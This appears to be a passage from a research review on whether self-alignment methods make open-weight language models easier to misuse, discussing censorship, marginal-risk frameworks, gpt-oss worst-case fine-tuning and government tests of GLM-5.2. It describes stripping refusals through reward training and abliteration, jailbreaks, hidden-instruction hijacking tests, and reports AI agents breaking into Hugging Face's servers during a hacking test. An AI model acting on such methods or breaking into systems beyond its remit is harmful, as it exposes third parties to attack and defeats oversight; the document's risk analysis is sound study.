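| Win rate | 51.1% | 69.2% | 72.4% | 22.9% | 33.3% | 53.7% |

After SAO, Gemma answered 16 more of the 500 Math500 problems correctly, and each score has a standard error of about two points from chance alone. SAO's other changes are no larger. The method does almost nothing for someone who wants a model that knows more or reasons better, which fits the theory that self-training mostly makes existing abilities more reliable.

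SAO raised the win rate a lot, but training on public labels raised it more for both models, and three times as much for Llama. Training on public labels also lowered Llama's GSM8K score by 20 points, a loss SAO avoided. So for someone who already has a public dataset, SAO's main advantage is that it does less damage to other skills.

None of these tests measures a dangerous skill. Fraud and propaganda depend less on maths than on fluent, thorough and well-organised text, which is closer to what scores well on chat benchmarks. SAO might therefore help a scammer more than we would expect from the maths scores. But Yin and colleagues didn't test whether people find the trained model's answers more convincing, and distillation from a stronger model can teach the same style.

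Majority voting and confidence rewards produced much larger gains in maths, at least on some models, but neither method can give a model dangerous knowledge it lacks.

ICM raises a different risk, because the ability it elicited in the blog experiment, guessing whether the author was a man, can itself be abused. A blogger's sex is rarely secret, but a government or a stalker would be more interested in religion, sexuality or politics. People who have reason to hide these traits won't volunteer as labelled examples, so a method that needs no labels would be most useful for inferring them. The ability to detect political leaning, at least, seems easy to elicit, since nearly every unsupervised method that Canavan and colleagues tried sorted statements by leaning when the researchers had asked for something else.

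Still, ICM may add little to what the model can already do. When Shrivastava and colleagues repeated the blog test, the untrained model came within about five points of ICM's original score. Most of the privacy risk comes from the base model, and anyone who can download it can prompt it without using ICM.

### More obedience

Obedience matters more for misuse, since a model that can do harm but won't follow instructions is of little use to a criminal. *Constitutional AI* provides some direct evidence. Crowdworkers tried to bait an assistant into harmful answers and rated their success from 0 to 4, and the team trained a model to predict these ratings. By this measure, the assistant trained only for helpfulness became more harmful during training, while those also trained for harmlessness became less harmful. Bai and colleagues think the helpful-only assistant was becoming more willing to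 assist with dangerous tasks. That assistant learned from human feedback, though, so the result shows the effect of obedience without measuring how much self-alignment adds to it.

*Think-with-Rubrics* comes closer, because Yu and colleagues rewarded their model for meeting its own checklists, counting firm requirements double. After training on this reward, the model's score on IFBench, a test of following instructions, rose from 60 to 75 out of 100. One test prompt asked for essay advice written in capital letters and in no more than 30 words. An ordinarily trained model ignored the capitals, while a model trained to follow its own checklist met every requirement.

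The reward depends only on whether the answer meets the checklist, and a checklist can require anything. Yu and colleagues also gave the checklists to another model as a guide for judging answers. On safety questions, the judge was right 66% of the time with checklists from before the reinforcement learning and 58% of the time with checklists from after it. The drop was almost as large when the training used the dataset's reference checklists, so self-generated checklists aren't the obvious cause. But nothing in the training preserved the model's ability to judge what is safe as it got better at following instructions.

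A trainer can only use self-alignment for aims that the model already recognises. ICM, for example, failed to discover a preference for poems about the sun. This limit rules out few malicious aims, because a model trained on ordinary text can already recognise what counts as flattering a leader, frightening a pensioner or avoiding a subject. Bai and colleagues expect that written principles could change a model's tone or personality, or its answers to particular kinds of question. They had harmless uses in mind, such as an assistant that adds heavy caveats to certain advice.

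How much self-alignment adds depends on what the trainer wants. Public helpfulness labels are enough for someone who only needs a compliant assistant, and an altered model may comply without any training. For an unusual aim, such as promoting one political party's line on every subject, there may be no suitable dataset, but the trainer could write a page of principles and have the model generate the data.

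Distillation could do this too, but the provider of a closed teacher model can notice the pattern and shut down the account. Self-alignment avoids that risk, though so does distilling a large open-weight model.

An assistant's earlier safety training may also hinder misuse. Gemma declined to write prompts for a few of the personas from Yin and colleagues, even though their purpose was innocent. An assistant that judges its own answers might likewise prefer its refusals. Nobody has tested how well such habits survive when the trainer is trying to remove them.

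### Fewer people who see the data

Anthropic's AI-labelled comparisons for harmlessness contain more than 365,000 answers. Under ordinary human feedback, people would have read all of them, which is unnecessary when a model is the judge.

Labellers can notice that a model has picked up a strange habit. They might also realise that their instructions serve a bad purpose and refuse the work or tell a journalist. Bai and colleagues warn only about the loss of testing and observation. The claim that labellers also act as a check on the developer's intentions goes further and has less support. A developer with something to hide can split the work into innocuous pieces or hire people who agree with the aim.

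The effect on observation is easier to see, and it also applies to honest developers. Developers can replace human labellers and still have people test the model. When Bai and colleagues tested their models, crowdworkers made more than 18,000 comparisons across 24 versions. A laboratory with less money may skip such tests, and it will then know less about its model than one that paid people to label the data.

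Self-alignment gives more secrecy to a company or ministry that would otherwise commission thousands of human judgments, because a few engineers can now do the whole job in private. A criminal gang gains little secrecy, because it would never have hired labellers. It would have used a public dataset or an altered model, and nobody monitors those either.

Outsiders can read only the principles that a developer publishes, and a developer with bad aims could publish one set and train on another. This weakens the argument that written principles are easy to inspect, which Anthropic's summary presents as a benefit for users and regulators.

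### Censorship by states and companies

Ball and Hackemann (2026), in the conference paper "Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit", worry less about criminals than about governments and the large companies that train models. They argue that alignment methods serve any purpose equally well. For example, the training that stops a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre.

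Ball and Hackemann distinguish censorship, which makes information unavailable, from manipulation, which distorts what users believe without their noticing. Every form of alignment suppresses or changes some outputs, and societies disagree about where free speech ends, so misuse needs a narrower test. Even under the strictest definition, Ball and Hackemann count training as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression and access to information, or if it serves the private interests of a few powerful people at the expense of users who can neither see nor challenge the decision.

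They then go through the points at which a developer can shape a model, with reported cases for each.

| Point of control | What the controller needs | Depth of the change | Reported case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing the text for the original training | The whole training process and very large computing power | Fundamental | Chinese companies filter out text using lists of forbidden keywords |
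| Training the finished base model | The model's weights and moderate to high computing power | Persistent, but reversible | China's internet regulator requires sets of questions that models must refuse |
| Controlling the model in use | Access to the running system and little computing power | Superficial | Changes to the hidden instructions of Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, apparently shifted its political answers |

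Self-alignment belongs in the middle row. Ball and Hackemann single out methods based on written guidelines, including Constitutional AI, as especially flexible because a provider can change how a model is aligned by editing the text.

The cited evidence that governments already steer this kind of training comes from China. The regulator there reportedly requires companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions that test whether a model's answers are "safe", and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must decline. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. In May 2024 the regulator revealed plans for a chatbot that follows political guidelines, including Xi Jinping's 14-point philosophy.

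Ball and Hackemann show convincingly that governments and companies use alignment to control information, but not that self-alignment helps them do it. The lists of prompts to refuse are ordinary training and test data, which people can write and check. A government that can demand 70,000 test questions from every company can get enough labels without self-alignment. The Grok case involved no training.

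A censor might care more about speed than money. Forbidden subjects change with the news, and a provider that trains on guidelines can add a line to them and generate new examples the same day. The model can also apply a general rule to questions that a list of banned topics would miss. SGASA, in which a model writes its own guideline, would work the same way if its few human labels marked political questions as harmful. No one has reported a government or company doing this, but it is the most plausible way self-alignment could improve on existing censorship.

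The price of labels does matter to fraudsters and extremist groups, but Ball and Hackemann set aside people who adapt someone else's model because such people have few resources and limited reach. So the groups that benefit most from the saving are the least able to carry out mass censorship. But a small group can commit fraud or harassment without millions of users.

Ball and Hackemann also explain why they want alignment research to continue. They point to reported suicides after conversations with poorly aligned models, and to criminals and terrorists who would find an unprotected model more useful. Systems that act with less human oversight will also do more damage when they go wrong, and Ball and Hackemann consider alignment critical if AI ever matches people across most tasks.

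They discuss two positions opposed to their own. One is that alignment should stop, because adults can decide for themselves what to read, and nobody expects Microsoft to check every Word document for harmful content. On this view, jailbreaks are a kind of insurance, like the virtual private networks people use to get around internet censorship. The argument works better for information than for instructions that endanger others. Stopping alignment research also wouldn't stop censors, who can use keyword filters and hidden instructions without it.

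One objection is that the warning is exaggerated, because a government can ban foreign models outright, as China has done, and courts in liberal democracies protect free speech. Ball and Hackemann answer that legal protection depends on a state that is willing and able to enforce it. They add that in the United States, the First Amendment may even protect a private company that manipulates its own model's answers.

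They propose better benchmarks for detecting censorship, disclosure of training methods to independent auditors, education for users, and competition between models. Self-alignment would help competition by letting more developers offer alternatives, but it does not lower the cost of training a base model, which is the larger barrier to entry. They also ask researchers to think harder about misuse in their own papers. A review of impact statements from one major conference in 2020 found that most discussed the subject only superficially and stressed the benefits. The brief statements in SAO and *Think-with-Rubrics* fit that description.

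### Whether alignment itself makes misuse possible

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make a more general argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean a hypothetical system that surpasses people at almost every kind of intellectual work. An AGI whose goals differ from ours might take control from humanity. Making it do what its operators want would reduce that risk but could increase the risk of misuse, because the operators could use its power against everyone else.

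Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the group whose goals a system follows its alignment target. If the target is a single company, the system gives no weight to the interests of anyone outside it, so there is no limit to how far it might go against those interests. If the target were everyone whose interests count morally, nobody would be left out, and the argument that alignment makes misuse easier would fail. They conclude that alignment does not by definition lead to misuse. Whether it does in practice depends on the methods people use.

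They think several current methods probably do raise the risk, including human feedback and Constitutional AI. Without any alignment, a person could hardly get a powerful system to carry out a plan. These methods make its behaviour predictable and useful, and others can apply the same methods later to replace the original goals. They describe two ways in which this could happen:

- Users might talk an existing system into helping them. The more helpful and honest the system is, the more useful its help will be if its harmlessness training fails.
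- Designers might train the system towards harmful goals, either on their own initiative or because a government forces them to.

Self-alignment matters mainly for misuse by people who retrain a model. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe that users who can download or retrain a model are in much the same position as its designers. The cheaper training data that self-alignment provides makes it easier for these users to retrain the model for harmful purposes.

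They also consider whether a sufficiently capable system might resist misuse on its own. It could if its goals included doing so, but there is little commercial demand for an assistant that refuses its owner. Some safety researchers are even working towards the opposite, systems that people can always correct, and anyone who can correct such a system can also repurpose it.

This argument is weaker for present models, because people can already use them with very little alignment. LLaMA-65b, a base model, behaved like a simple assistant when Sun and colleagues gave it a long enough prompt. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung say only that a milder form of the trade-off might exist for current systems, and they call the whole matter "necessarily speculative".

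Alignment also has several components, which can affect misuse in opposite ways. Training for harmlessness is one of them, and in Anthropic's experiment it made the assistant less harmful. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that it counteracts the danger, but they argue that a system without training in helpfulness or honesty would be much less dangerous to begin with. The outcome depends on who controls the training and which aims they choose, and self-alignment does not determine either.

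Even if the argument is right, it applies to human feedback as much as to self-alignment. It counts against self-alignment in particular only if cheaper or more private training lets people succeed who would otherwise have failed.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung favour measures that reduce both dangers. One is research on robustness, which keeps a model's behaviour stable when someone tries to trick it. Others are independent risk assessments, legal liability and rules that make providers identify their customers. Identifying customers would do little about self-alignment on open models, because an SAO run needs roughly 40 GPU-hours by the earlier estimate, far too few to stand out from ordinary use of a cloud service. The same is true of most other ways of adapting a small model.

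### The missing measurement

No published study appears to measure how much self-alignment helps malicious users. The papers that introduce the methods test chat, maths or refusals, and the two papers on dual use rely on conceptual arguments and reported cases. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite some research that measures whether a language model helps people plan a biological attack, but that research compares people who have a model with people who have only the internet, so it can't show what difference the training method makes.

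A useful experiment would give several teams the same open-weight model, budget and aim, with safe stand-ins for harmful tasks. One team would use only self-alignment, and the others would use public labels, distillation or an already altered model. If the self-alignment team did no better than the rest, the misuse argument would apply to open models in general, not to self-alignment in particular. The experiment would also need to test an unusual aim for which no public dataset exists, because self-alignment is most likely to have an advantage there.

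## What released open-weight models show

Without such an experiment, released models offer some indirect evidence. Developers of open-weight models often publish technical reports on how they trained them, and anyone with enough computing power can test the models. Several large developers now have their models judge their own answers, but they combine this with so many other kinds of feedback that it is hard to tell what the self-judging achieved.

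### Self-judging in technical reports

The Chinese company DeepSeek was an early adopter of self-alignment. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the team scored maths and programming answers with fixed rules and test cases wherever it could. For open-ended requests such as creative writing, it followed the Constitutional AI approach and used DeepSeek-V3's votes on answers as feedback.

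The team also tested DeepSeek-V3 as a judge on RewardBench. It averaged 87.0% with a single verdict and 89.6% with a vote over six verdicts. The best version of GPT-4o scored 86.7%, and the best version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 88.7%. A small laboratory with the hardware to run a 671-billion-parameter model could therefore download a judge about as good as the closed ones of late 2024.

Voting removed only about a fifth of the errors. If the six votes were independent and each had an 87% chance of being right, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. Most errors must therefore recur across votes.

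DeepSeek reports "notable alignment effects" from this feedback but doesn't compare the model's scores with and without it. Human annotators also contributed to the training by checking example answers that an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote for creative writing, role-play and simple questions. On AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the finished assistant had a length-controlled win rate of 70.0%, compared with 50.5% for DeepSeek-V2.5.

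Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has a more elaborate system. The Kimi website calls it a "self-judging mechanism", and the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) explains how it works:

1. Before reinforcement learning, the team teaches K2 to judge, using a mixture of public and in-house preference datasets.
2. K2 writes several answers to a general request.
3. K2 compares the answers in pairs and ranks them, using written rubrics. Some rubrics describe the assistant's basic values and others aim to prevent reward hacking. The company's data team writes further ones for particular kinds of request.
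4. The ranking becomes the reward from which K2 learns.
5. Throughout this training, the team keeps updating the judge on tasks with checkable answers, such as maths problems.

Simpler self-judging methods have nothing outside the model to correct a biased judge, and the updates on checkable tasks address this weakness. It is less certain that practice at judging maths makes a model better at judging essays, although the Kimi team believes it does. K2 may also weigh the rubrics against what the report calls its "internal priors", so the rubrics don't fully determine which answers it rewards.

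The Kimi team also trained K2 for safety, starting with human-written prompts about risks such as violence, fraud and discrimination. An attack model turned these prompts into jailbreaks, and a judge model classified each jailbreak as successful or unsuccessful.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reduces the human contribution further. For tasks that are hard to check, the team dropped the usual reward model, which needs many human labels. The model that writes the answers also scores them against rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains both skills together. The team says this took "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations", but gives no number.

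These verdicts affect the finished model only indirectly. DeepSeek first trains several specialist models, each for a different field, and then merges them through distillation. The final model writes its own answers and learns to predict each next token as the specialists would:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}} = \sum_{i} w_i \, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist $i$, $w_i$ is its weight and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between the final model's predictions and the specialist's. DeepSeek trained the specialists itself, so it can distill from them without depending on another provider.

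| | What the model judges | Human input | Other feedback and data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Answers to open-ended questions, by voting | Annotators who checked example answers | Rules and code tests; a reward model built from DeepSeek-V3; reasoning examples based on DeepSeek-R1 |
| Kimi K2 | Answers to subjective requests, in pairs | Some of the rubrics and example answers; safety prompts | Preference datasets; answer keys and code tests; examples from earlier Kimi models |
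| DeepSeek-V4 | Answers that are hard to check, using rubrics | A "minimal set" of annotations | Rules and code tests; DeepSeek's own specialist models |

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds similar written criteria in the reports on Qwen3 and GLM-5. For GLM-5, the Chinese company Z.ai defined criteria for chat and role-play, including creativity, coherence and consistency over long dialogues. The existence of written criteria doesn't mean that the model applied them to its own answers, and according to the survey, developers often document these practices only in part.

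These companies can afford human labels, so their use of self-judging suggests that it has advantages besides price, such as speed. Their use of it doesn't show that small laboratories can get the same results, since the largest version of DeepSeek-V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than 170 times as many as the Gemma model in the SAO experiments.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

A technical report describes a model as its developer released it, but a malicious user can train it further. OpenAI tried to measure this risk before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. It trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

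They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good infrastructure and at least $1 million of computing time, but could not build such a model from scratch. This budget is more than 10,000 times the estimated cost of one SAO run.

The team used a short round of reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, while its general abilities stayed about the same. Others have published similar "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models.

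For biology, the team trained the model to use a web browser and gave it public and internal datasets. It also had OpenAI's closed model o3 insert mistakes into laboratory protocols to train gpt-oss to find them. Some of the improvement came from removing refusals. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the experts' score of about 20%. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in protocols.

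Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained gpt-oss with a version of o3 that doesn't refuse. On OpenAI's four biology tests, gpt-oss scored one point higher on one and lower on the other three. On four further tests, which the team ran with the non-profit SecureBio, the two models scored about the same on average, and gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek-R1 with a browser.

Training on 264 challenges from hacking competitions had little effect. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Most failures came from problems that weren't specific to hacking, such as managing time badly or giving up on promising approaches too soon.

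The team also tried two techniques that resemble self-alignment but changed only how the model worked during the test, not its training. Taking the most common of several answers did not improve scores on two biology tests. In the hacking challenges, the model proposed several next steps and chose the one it judged best, which improved its score by at most four percentage points. These results fit the theory that a model's own judgment adds little when it lacks the underlying skill, but two experiments on one model are weak evidence.

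According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also considered marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what people can already do. On most of the biology tests, another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss.

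OpenAI retrained only its own model, so it probably underestimated what the other open models could do and overestimated how much gpt-oss adds. But a determined attacker might also make gpt-oss more capable than OpenAI did, because OpenAI used small training sets and simple tools and didn't try adding back the hazardous biology texts it had filtered out of the original training data. OpenAI also wanted to release the model it was testing, and it ran the tests itself apart from the work with SecureBio, although outsiders had written or helped to write many of the questions and challenges.

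The result applies to one model from 2025. Wallace and colleagues warned that if AI kept improving at a similar pace, even small open models might reach the High level.

### Tests of GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) says the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at that time. CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own servers, as a private user might.

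CAISI ran two tests of whether GLM-5.2 would help with hacking. In the first, it made 30 requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. In the second, CAISI gave it ten practical tasks from ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model turns known software flaws into working attacks. These tasks didn't state a malicious purpose, and the model never refused.

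The model's refusals therefore seem to depend more on how a request sounds than on what the answer would enable. An attacker could get help by not stating the purpose. But security researchers also build such attacks to test their own systems, so a model that refused all of these tasks would be less useful to defenders.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. The test measured whether the models complied and how much relevant detail they gave, but not whether the answers were correct.

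GLM-5.2 did better in tests of agent hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in an email or document that the model handles for its user. None of 31 public attacks succeeded. When CAISI used an automated system to develop new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than other open models did, but not for as long as the closed American ones.

SaferAI, a non-profit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which cites a TechCrunch report. This result is harsher than CAISI's, but the two are compatible on hacking, because CAISI also saw no refusals when it set practical tasks instead of openly malicious requests. A refusal rate therefore means little without a description of the tasks.

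Some of the difference in refusals that CAISI found between GLM-5.2 and American models may also come from filters rather than training. CAISI left on any filters that OpenAI and Anthropic run alongside their models, because the public gets the models with those filters. GLM-5.2 had no such filter, and neither would a copy that someone runs privately. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that a developer can't impose such filters on everyone once the weights are public. CAISI also measured only how easily someone can misuse GLM-5.2 through prompts, without altering the model.

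### How far open models trail closed ones

How much harm an open model can do also depends on its abilities. CAISI estimated these by combining many benchmarks into one score per model. It assumes that model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$, that task $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$, and that the model solves the task with probability

$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. CAISI converts $\theta$ to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. A model with a 50% chance of solving a task would have a chance of about 91% if it scored 400 points more.

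By this measure, GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, which puts it about six months behind. In hacking, it matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, a gap of about four months. But the gap varies widely between benchmarks (scores below, in percent).

| | GLM-5.2 (open) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
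| ExploitBench (building attacks) | 21.4 | – | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking challenges) | 39.3 | about 32 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| FrontierScience (difficult science problems) | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school competition maths) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

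CAISI switched off the closed models' external filters for these ability tests, but not for the refusal tests. The open models nearly match the closed ones in maths and on GPQA, where every model scores above 90%, leaving little room for differences. On the two hacking benchmarks and PortBench, which require longer practical work, GLM-5.2 scores about 37 to 56% of the best closed result.

UK AISI sees a similar pattern within hacking. The gap between open and closed models is larger in its simulated networks, where a model must carry out many steps in a row, than in its narrower hacking tasks. It treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks. It also can't always tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks a hacking skill or because it can't keep a long plan going.

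Developers' own figures tend to make the gap look smaller. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, which CAISI keeps private so that developers can't train on it, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

The same caution applies to the successor, GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws in software. It beat two leading closed models there, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed both on ExploitBench. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model. If independent tests confirm these scores, the gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models has narrowed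 considerably since June.

### What else could explain the progress

Open models have become more capable while their developers adopted self-judging, but other changes over the same period could explain most or all of the improvement.

**Better base models.** DeepSeek compared the base versions of V3.2 and V4-Pro, before either had any assistant training. Scores rose from 28.3 to 55.2 on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual knowledge, and from 65.5 to 73.5 on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. Self-judging can't have contributed to these gains because it comes later in training.

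**Distillation.** DeepSeek's V3 report describes training an older model, V2.5, with and without reasoning examples based on DeepSeek-R1. The examples raised its score on MATH-500 from 74.6 to 83.2 and on LiveCodeBench from 31.1 to 37.4, while its maths answers became about twice as long. A model might also be distilled from a competitor's model. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers at the security company Graphistry suggest that GLM-5.2 may be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. They have not proved this, and GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai, did not respond to Axios' request for comment.

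Z.ai improved GLM-5.3's hacking through ordinary training on that skill, in which the model practised finding software flaws in controlled environments. A program can often check whether an attempt at such a task worked, so the model doesn't need to judge its own attempts.

It is equally hard to link self-judging to what these models refuse. GLM-5.2 helps develop attacks, but this could come from a gap in its safety training or a deliberate choice to serve security researchers. OpenAI's experiment shows that rewarding compliance is enough to remove refusals almost completely, however the developer trained them in.

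A developer could measure the contribution of self-judging the way DeepSeek tested distillation, by training the same model twice, once with its own verdicts and once without. DeepSeek could have done this for V3's votes but published no such comparison.

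## How the open-weight debate weighs the trade-off

Nobody has measured how much self-judging contributed to the latest open models, but their developers still had to decide whether to publish the weights, and governments had to decide whether to let them. A developer can't recall weights that thousands of people have copied. Much of the debate relies on a test from 2024, which compares what people can do with a released model to what they can already do without it.

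### The marginal-risk test

The marginal-risk test comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024), a position paper by 25 researchers, some of them at companies that publish open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face. The paper defines marginal risk as the amount by which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or existing technology. For instance, an open model that gives accurate information about a dangerous virus adds little risk if a web search finds the same information.

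A review of seven misuse studies, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, found that six left out part of the analysis. Those studies may still be right about the danger, but on their own they don't show that open models increase it.

Kapoor and colleagues also considered the marginal risk of non-consensual sexual images from open image models to be considerable, because people had retrained the models to depict particular individuals and shared the retrained versions, which non-experts could use. They considered the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, partly because they knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with an open model, but they were assessing models far weaker at hacking than GLM-5.2. The image case is the closer parallel to self-alignment because the harm came from cheap customisation.

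The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, used the same test in a July 2024 report on powerful open-weight models. Under the definition in NTIA's *Background* chapter, a risk is marginal only if it is:

- greater for models with published weights than for comparable closed models;
- greater for these models than for other technology, including search engines and smaller AI models;
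- greater than the risk from weights that are already public.

The NTIA cites models with fewer than 10 billion parameters as an example of smaller models. This includes Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, the main models in the SAO experiments. If a retrained 9-billion-parameter model is good enough for a scam, the scam doesn't count as a marginal risk of releasing a larger model.

If each new model is compared with weights that are already public, every release can pass by being only slightly more dangerous than the last, while the total risk keeps growing. NTIA partly anticipates this, warning that the existence of unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute another equally unsafe one, but it sets no limit on total risk.

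NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government not to restrict open weights at that time, but to collect evidence and keep the option of restricting some kinds of model later. The agency acknowledged that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after a dangerous model had been released.

Kapoor and colleagues don't present their test as a complete guide to release decisions. It doesn't weigh the benefits of a release against the risks, and it can't account for dangers that nobody has thought of.

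### What changes if anyone can realign the model

Suppose that anyone who downloads a model can realign it without human labels or a proprietary judge. Whether this should change a developer's decision depends on a comparison between four situations. Let $H(r,s)$ be the expected harm, where $r$ is 1 if the developer releases the model and 0 if not, and $s$ is 1 if self-alignment is available and 0 if not. Other ways of retraining a model are available in all four. Self-alignment then changes the marginal risk of the release by

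$$\big[H(1,1) - H(0,1)\big] - \big[H(1,0) - H(0,0)\big]$$

Suppose existing open models cause 100 units of harm and a new release would raise this to 110, a marginal risk of 10. If self-alignment adds 5 units whether or not the developer releases the model, the totals become 105 and 115. Total harm is higher, but the marginal risk of the release is still 10. It rises only if self-alignment adds more harm when the new model is available than when only the old ones are. For example, if the totals are 105 and 120, the marginal risk is 15.

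People can already use self-alignment on the models they have, so some of its effect cancels out. But it probably doesn't cancel completely, because a stronger model is usually a better judge of its own answers.

The table below applies the six steps of Kapoor and colleagues' framework to self-alignment.

| Step | Question | Answer for self-alignment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat | Who would misuse the model, and how? | Mainly someone with an unusual aim and no suitable dataset, such as a party that wants a chatbot to repeat its line on every subject |
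| Existing risk | How much of this harm happens without the release? | People can already retrain or prompt older open models for the same purpose |
| Existing defences | What limits the harm now? | Websites can remove fake accounts, and closed providers can cut off customers, but nobody monitors a private copy |
| Evidence of marginal risk | What shows that the release adds harm? | No study isolates the effect of self-alignment |
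| New defences | How easily could society respond? | More easily where the results spread in public than during training, which can take as little as tens of GPU-hours |
| Uncertainty | What does the answer assume? | That later methods won't get much more out of the same weights |

Self-alignment adds very little for someone who only wants a model that stops refusing. A common technique called abliteration removes refusals by altering the model's weights. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, a search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, finds more than 8,000 models. The head of Mindgard, a security company, told CBS that every open-weight model has such a version.

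The last row of the table matters most for a release decision. The developer decides once, but people can keep retraining the weights for years with methods that don't exist yet. A cautious developer should therefore assume that users can replace a model's refusals, tone and political opinions, and base the decision mainly on what the model knows and can do. OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss showed that refusals can be replaced, and self-alignment extends this kind of retraining to more unusual aims.

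Self-alignment also changes the benefits of open weights. The first benefit Kapoor and colleagues list is that downstream developers can decide what behaviour is acceptable, which closed providers otherwise decide alone. Self-alignment makes it cheaper for developers to use this power. It also lets a careful developer add refusals to a model released with too few, as SGASA did, though the model then refused more innocent requests too.

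### The letter of July 2026

The debate became heated in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The model performed nearly as well as the best American ones, and reports followed that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, a group of technology companies published an open letter against premature restrictions.

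News reports give very different numbers of signatories because the list kept growing. The launch version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 25, not including OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Xinhua counted 32 a day later, including OpenAI, in *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). PPC Land reported 77 a few days after that, and Willison counted 235 by 2 August in *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The version on Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) page had more than 270 on 3 August, including Google.

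The signatories argue that open weights give universities and small companies access to advanced models, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one provider. They concede "real and distinct risks", since nobody can control released weights and modified versions are hard to trace. But they say that defenders need models as capable as those of attackers, and that outsiders can find and fix faults in a model they can examine. They add that closed models can also fail or be misused in ways outsiders can't see.

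Many signatories have a commercial interest in this position. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Microsoft rents out computers to run them. That doesn't make their arguments wrong, but the letter contains no measurements to support its claims about safety.

An incident that month gives some support to the claim about defenders. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers during a test of their hacking skills. CBS News reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, the safeguards on closed models such as Claude Opus and Fable blocked its attempts, apparently misclassifying the work as an attack. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead.

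This shows that a defender may need a model without a provider's safeguards, at least when the provider can't tell defence from attack. But this is one case, and a closed provider could address it by giving verified defenders a less restricted version. The attack also supports the letter's point that closed models aren't inherently safe, since the agents that carried it out belonged to a closed-model company.

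### Anthropic's reply and two other positions

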